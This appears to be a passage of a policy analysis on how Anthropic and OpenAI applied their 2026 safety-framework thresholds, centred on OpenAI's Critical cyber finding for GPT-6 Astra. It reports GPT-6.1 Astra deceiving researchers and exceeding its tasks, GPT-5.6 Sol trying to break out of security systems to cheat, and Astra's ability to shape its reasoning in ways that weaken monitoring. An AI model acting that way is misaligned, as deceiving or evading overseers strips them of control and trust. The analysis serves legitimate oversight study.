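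In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic supported its conclusion about automated research with internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing by Anthropic. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

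Two months later, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model's capability gains were above the previous trend. It attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model".

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to a blog post on the second report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models scored so high that the tests could no longer show how far they were from the threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models by the outside evaluator METR, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

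Anthropic therefore depended more on the trend. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the August report as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not.

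METR published a broader investigation on the same day, November 5. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times, too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed, because it could not have shown that it was far enough below. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic had actually crossed it.

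Outsiders could not easily check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's assessment of the threshold on which Anthropic's strictest rules depend.

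Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly to this verdict because METR had just estimated the acceleration at close to a factor of two.

But on November 10, the day before Mowshowitz's review appeared, Anthropic had told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found this in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus. In the previous amendment, on November 2, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the new determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom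 or on its policy page.

The two documents are compatible because one covers a single model and the other covers the company's research as a whole. Anthropic deserves credit for including expectations in its definition, whereas Google's research threshold applies only after AI has accelerated the work. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators and that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterward. Outsiders need to see the forecasts a company relies on, but METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss.

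The determination's effect is less clear. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development that AI searches for suspicious behavior by people or models, systematic alignment assessments, and better internal testing of safeguards. Before the determination, Anthropic had started the security projects in April and completed the testing goal in October. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

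The policy is also unclear about cases like the one in November, when Anthropic had met the automated research threshold as a company but did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met it. The duties to seek outside review and, in some situations, to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy would not require outside review until Anthropic decided that a particular model had crossed, although in practice Anthropic had already given METR extensive access.

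On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even when not required to. The 2023 policy had provided for a pause in training. A pause in general release does less to address the danger of automated research, which arises inside the company.

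### How Anthropic judged the novel weapons threshold

Anthropic rewrote the novel weapons threshold in version 3.3, on May 26. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help expert-backed teams obtain weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now a model must be able to replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold CB-2. Such a model would let a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

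The new wording is more precise, and Anthropic lowered the level of harm to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, replacing the shifting baseline that IAPS had criticized in the first policy. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Mowshowitz objected that the threshold now covers only models that replace experts and leaves out other ways of helping. A model that made a hundred competent teams somewhat more likely to succeed might be just as dangerous without replacing anyone.

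For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert testers, automated tests, and trials that measured how much the model helped people with a virology protocol and a catastrophic biology scenario. It concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons but fell short of the one for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty".

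Mowshowitz quotes more detailed results from the card for Mythos 5.2. Teams of experts had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model's help. One scenario was about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other was about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for reports that teams had written with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

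These results show large time savings, but they are less directly relevant to the threshold, because a team can work much faster and still lack the judgment of a leading specialist. The evidence on judgment favors Anthropic's conclusion. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was or cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

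Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what higher number would have meant that it had. Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a decision that Mowshowitz called "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thought this usually leads to good decisions but was not convinced it would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

Even an imperfect cutoff would help. Feasibility seems the most suitable measure, and Anthropic could have announced that a score of, say, 6 out of 10 would make it treat the next model as over the threshold unless it found a convincing reason not to. It could change the figure later. Without a cutoff, if the estimated saving rose from 15 days to 30 with the next model, nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic should change its verdict.

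### Cyberattacks never got a threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic put cyber operations on a list of capabilities that it would investigate and that might need stronger safeguards. It had not yet decided on a threshold or the safeguards, so the list resembled the Research Categories that OpenAI created six months later. Version 3.4 does not include the list, and neither it nor any earlier version gives cyberattacks their own threshold.

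Yet cyberattacks were the reason for Anthropic's most restrictive release decision before the November pause. On February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers a supply of such flaws in essentially all software. Anthropic restricted the model to partner organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws first.

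No threshold governed this decision. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had concluded under the policy's thresholds that catastrophic risks from the model remained low.

This is some evidence that a company can act responsibly without an if-then commitment. The decision was easy in one way, because an exploit either works or does not, and Anthropic could see directly what the model had done. But no rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, and none set the conditions for releasing the next one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the public release in June of an even more capable model, Fable 5. Its safeguards pass queries on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model. Cyber defenders got Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed.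 Anthropic may well have judged the safeguards correctly, but it had not set a standard beforehand that others could compare them with.

The August report left cyberattacks out of its main dangers. Anthropic could argue that they are not catastrophic enough to include. A large cyberattack might have counted as a catastrophe under the 2023 policy, but by 2026 the policy defined catastrophic risk by examples such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Mowshowitz understood the argument that cyberattacks alone fall short of this but still found the omission odd.

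The omission is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's proposal for legislation, which names offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Developers would have to test their models for all four, show how they had reduced the risks, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Anthropic would have to meet these requirements for cyber operations even though its own policy sets no threshold for them.

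## August to December 2026: OpenAI reaches a threshold whose safeguards were unwritten

Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI had two. If a model reached the higher one, Critical, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had published no such standard by August 2026, when it found that a model called Astra might be Critical. It released the model 27 days later as GPT-6 Astra.

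### What the April 2025 framework asked for

OpenAI described two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened systems have extra protections against attack). The other is to take only a general goal, then devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. OpenAI feared that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

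The halt rule applies at the Critical level in all three Tracked Categories. The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, so a written standard would be enough, even if nobody had yet built the safeguards. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI had described suitable safeguards for the High thresholds in an appendix and left the Critical standard for later.

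The framework names no test for Critical cyber capability either. OpenAI still judged earlier models against the threshold, and placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at High. But its cyber assessments had used simulated hacking contests and a set of known software flaws to test for High. Models eventually scored too well on these tests for the results to be useful. OpenAI had also run two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro, on GPT-5.6 Sol. When it reported Astra's results on these benchmarks, it gave no score at which a model would count as Critical.

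OpenAI was better prepared in biology. Astra's system card listed four tests for the Critical biology threshold, each with a cutoff, and OpenAI had surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of the cutoffs. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 against a cutoff of 0.60. OpenAI called the cutoffs preliminary and difficult to set, but readers can see how far Astra was from each one, which they cannot do for cybersecurity, where Astra crossed the threshold.

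OpenAI also had some warning. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had already come close to meeting OpenAI's own description of a Critical model. A competitor's result did not oblige OpenAI to act, but it was a strong sign that the company would soon need the standard it had not written. For biology, OpenAI had announced its safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

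### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from recent tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced stricter security controls and monitoring for Astra and said it was pausing internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet the controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

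On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described larger interruptions. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were a significant number of Astra workloads that needed better security. Other Astra training and testing continued under the new controls.

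OpenAI seems to have had a reason other than the framework for the two-week pause, although the pause resembles the halt described there. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused the training after the July attack on Hugging Face so that it could secure its training systems. Astra was not involved in that attack, so OpenAI would probably have paused this training even if Astra had been far below Critical. The threshold's effect is clearest in the measures of August 7, and the threshold may also have prolonged the delay to the largest run.

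| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What OpenAI held back | What it continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | None announced | Some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work afterward, under stricter controls |
| August 7 | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Astra work that did |
| August 18 | No change | The largest planned run and many Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
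| August 28 | No change announced | Some small experimental runs | A large run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Critical | Some small experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| September 3 | Critical | The most advanced cyber uses, except for selected testers | General release |

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

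Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the slowdown with the position of Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down because its own safety measures were solid enough.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI based its decision on automated benchmarks, trials run by its own experts, and outside testing. The benchmark results were impressive but inconclusive. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. A model gets partial credit for each step toward a working attack and full credit for running code of its choice. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest effort setting.

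That score has two weaknesses as evidence for the Critical threshold. The flaws were already known, whereas the threshold's definition concerns unknown ones. Some were also probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test with 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

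OpenAI also wrote a test called Sandbox Bench, which covers 22 pieces of software similar to those in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22, compared with 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is closer to the definition, although OpenAI noted that its security did not depend on these programs, because it had further layers of protection.

The expert trials came closest to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools, up to 64 helper agents and an initial goal. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the defenses in the public release. Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It gained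 full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

The security company Irregular found less evidence of dangerous ability than OpenAI's trials did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have used different targets or given the model less time and computing power. As Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024, a failed attempt does not show that a model lacks an ability, so the successes in OpenAI's trials should count for more than the failures in Irregular's.

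Irregular also gave Astra ten long attack scenarios, which are relevant to the other half of the definition. Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once. OpenAI did not report whether the targets were hardened or whether Astra's strategies were new, so the result alone does not show that Astra met this half.

OpenAI concluded from all the evidence together that Astra was Critical, though a skeptic could argue that it had not met the definition. The definition refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI's experts attacked only one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI never said how many would be enough. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously, since a company trying to avoid the Critical rating could have cited Irregular's results and kept the model at High.

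The decisive evidence therefore seems to have come mainly from work done for the occasion. OpenAI had some benchmarks beforehand and mentioned expert assessments as early as August 7, but those benchmarks measured how well a model handled known flaws. OpenAI assembled the newer version of ExploitBench that summer, from flaws disclosed between June and August, and its experts' trials had no published pass mark. OpenAI could still recognize a Critical model when it had one, because a working attack on a current browser is hard to misinterpret. But such an attack would not have shown how close GPT-5.6 Sol was to the threshold, which OpenAI needed to know to write the safeguards in time.

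### Did OpenAI halt?

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all training of Astra and its successors as soon as it could not rule out Critical, and waited until it had a Critical standard, but it did not. Some of the continued work is easy to excuse. OpenAI had to keep testing Astra to find out whether it had reached the threshold, and it gave safety and alignment work priority when moving projects to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training is harder to excuse, because training a model is development in any ordinary sense. OpenAI said it used this training to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going further.

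On a lenient reading, the rule never required OpenAI to halt. The framework applies the rule to a model that "reaches" the threshold, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had done so until September 1, when it already considered its safeguards sufficient. Everything it held back in August would then have been a voluntary precaution. This reading fits the text but leaves the rule with very little force, because a company could delay its finding until its safeguards were ready and then announce both together. OpenAI published its doubts within a day, but it also restarted a large training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

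OpenAI's response fell between the two readings. It acted on a result it could not rule out, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but it stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. This partial stop serves the rule's apparent purpose of preventing anyone from developing a Critical model without adequate protection. But it is a much weaker requirement than a halt, and OpenAI was writing the controls in the same weeks that it decided which work complied with them.

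The difference could matter in court if California's duty to comply covers the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that it had specified Critical controls by August 7, when it announced them, and the state could reply that a short list of measures is not a standard.

### The standard OpenAI wrote afterward

OpenAI wrote its safeguards for Critical cyber capability in stages between August 7 and September 3. By August 18, it had defined stronger security requirements for its research systems and begun implementing them. A passage in *Path to Astra* is the closest thing to a published Critical standard. In it, OpenAI says the safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using the model to attack hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without permission, both during development and after release.

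OpenAI did not say how well a safeguard must perform to meet these goals. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers cannot tell whether 85% would also have been acceptable. OpenAI also relied on other protections, including systems that check requests and answers. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership judged the safeguards, taken together, sufficient based on an internal report. OpenAI published a summary of that report.

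The evidence on unauthorized actions was mixed. In an OpenAI test modeled on the Hugging Face attack, models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI's second safeguard is monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning, and Astra is much better at controlling what it writes there. When told to reason in a particular way, such as thinking about something unrelated, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore appeared to need monitoring less, but if it did misbehave, part of the monitoring would be less reliable than before.

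It helped that OpenAI could separate Astra's most dangerous uses from the rest. It gave the public a version that refuses most advanced cyber work and reserved the fuller version for a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to get access later. This does little to reduce the danger inside the company, where OpenAI's staff and training systems need the model's full abilities.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar nobody had published

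Less than four weeks after releasing a Critical model, OpenAI shelved its successor, although it did not announce that the successor had crossed any new threshold. On September 28, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it.

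No named threshold in the Preparedness Framework required this decision. The High and Critical thresholds all describe a model's capabilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. The closest entry is Undermining Safeguards, a Research Category for which OpenAI had set no cutoff.

The framework may have required the decision indirectly. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable in cybersecurity as its predecessor, as seems likely, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra* includes "a very high standard for alignment" among the protections for such models. A more deceptive model would have made it harder to show that the safeguards were sufficient. But OpenAI had not published the standard, so outsiders could not tell how far the model had fallen short or what a later one would have to do to pass.

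In 2023, Hubinger thought nobody could yet test well how a model tends to behave. Three years later, OpenAI stopped a release because of such tests. The tests were probably good enough for this purpose because the result was bad. A model that deceives its testers has shown it is willing to deceive, but one that behaves well may be honest or may have recognized the test. OpenAI could therefore trust the unfavorable finding about GPT-6.1 Astra more than the favorable one about GPT-6 Astra.

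### A rewrite in progress

OpenAI promised on August 18 to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to combine the new safeguards and better reflect future models. It set no date for doing so, as with its earlier promise to work toward tests for its Research Categories. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework.

On September 28, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published part of its new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI made this binding, it would apply whether or not the model had reached a threshold and would not depend on a capability test. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wrote that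 it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains the safeguards at each stage from research to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring finds that a model has reached it. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This limit is the kind of specific standard that was missing in August, although it applies only after a problem is detected.

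The post describes OpenAI's practices and does not revise the Preparedness Framework, so the halt rule probably still stands as written in April 2025. For biology, OpenAI has at least begun preparing for the Critical level, with a two-day workshop of 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders and a growing list of safeguards it might use. Until it turns that list into a standard, a model that crosses the biology threshold would put OpenAI in the same position as Astra did. OpenAI would also find a partial halt harder to defend, because it has already seen this happen once.

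On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify where the threshold should lie or how a developer would pass. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure and tracks general progress, but it would not have shown that Astra could break into a browser.
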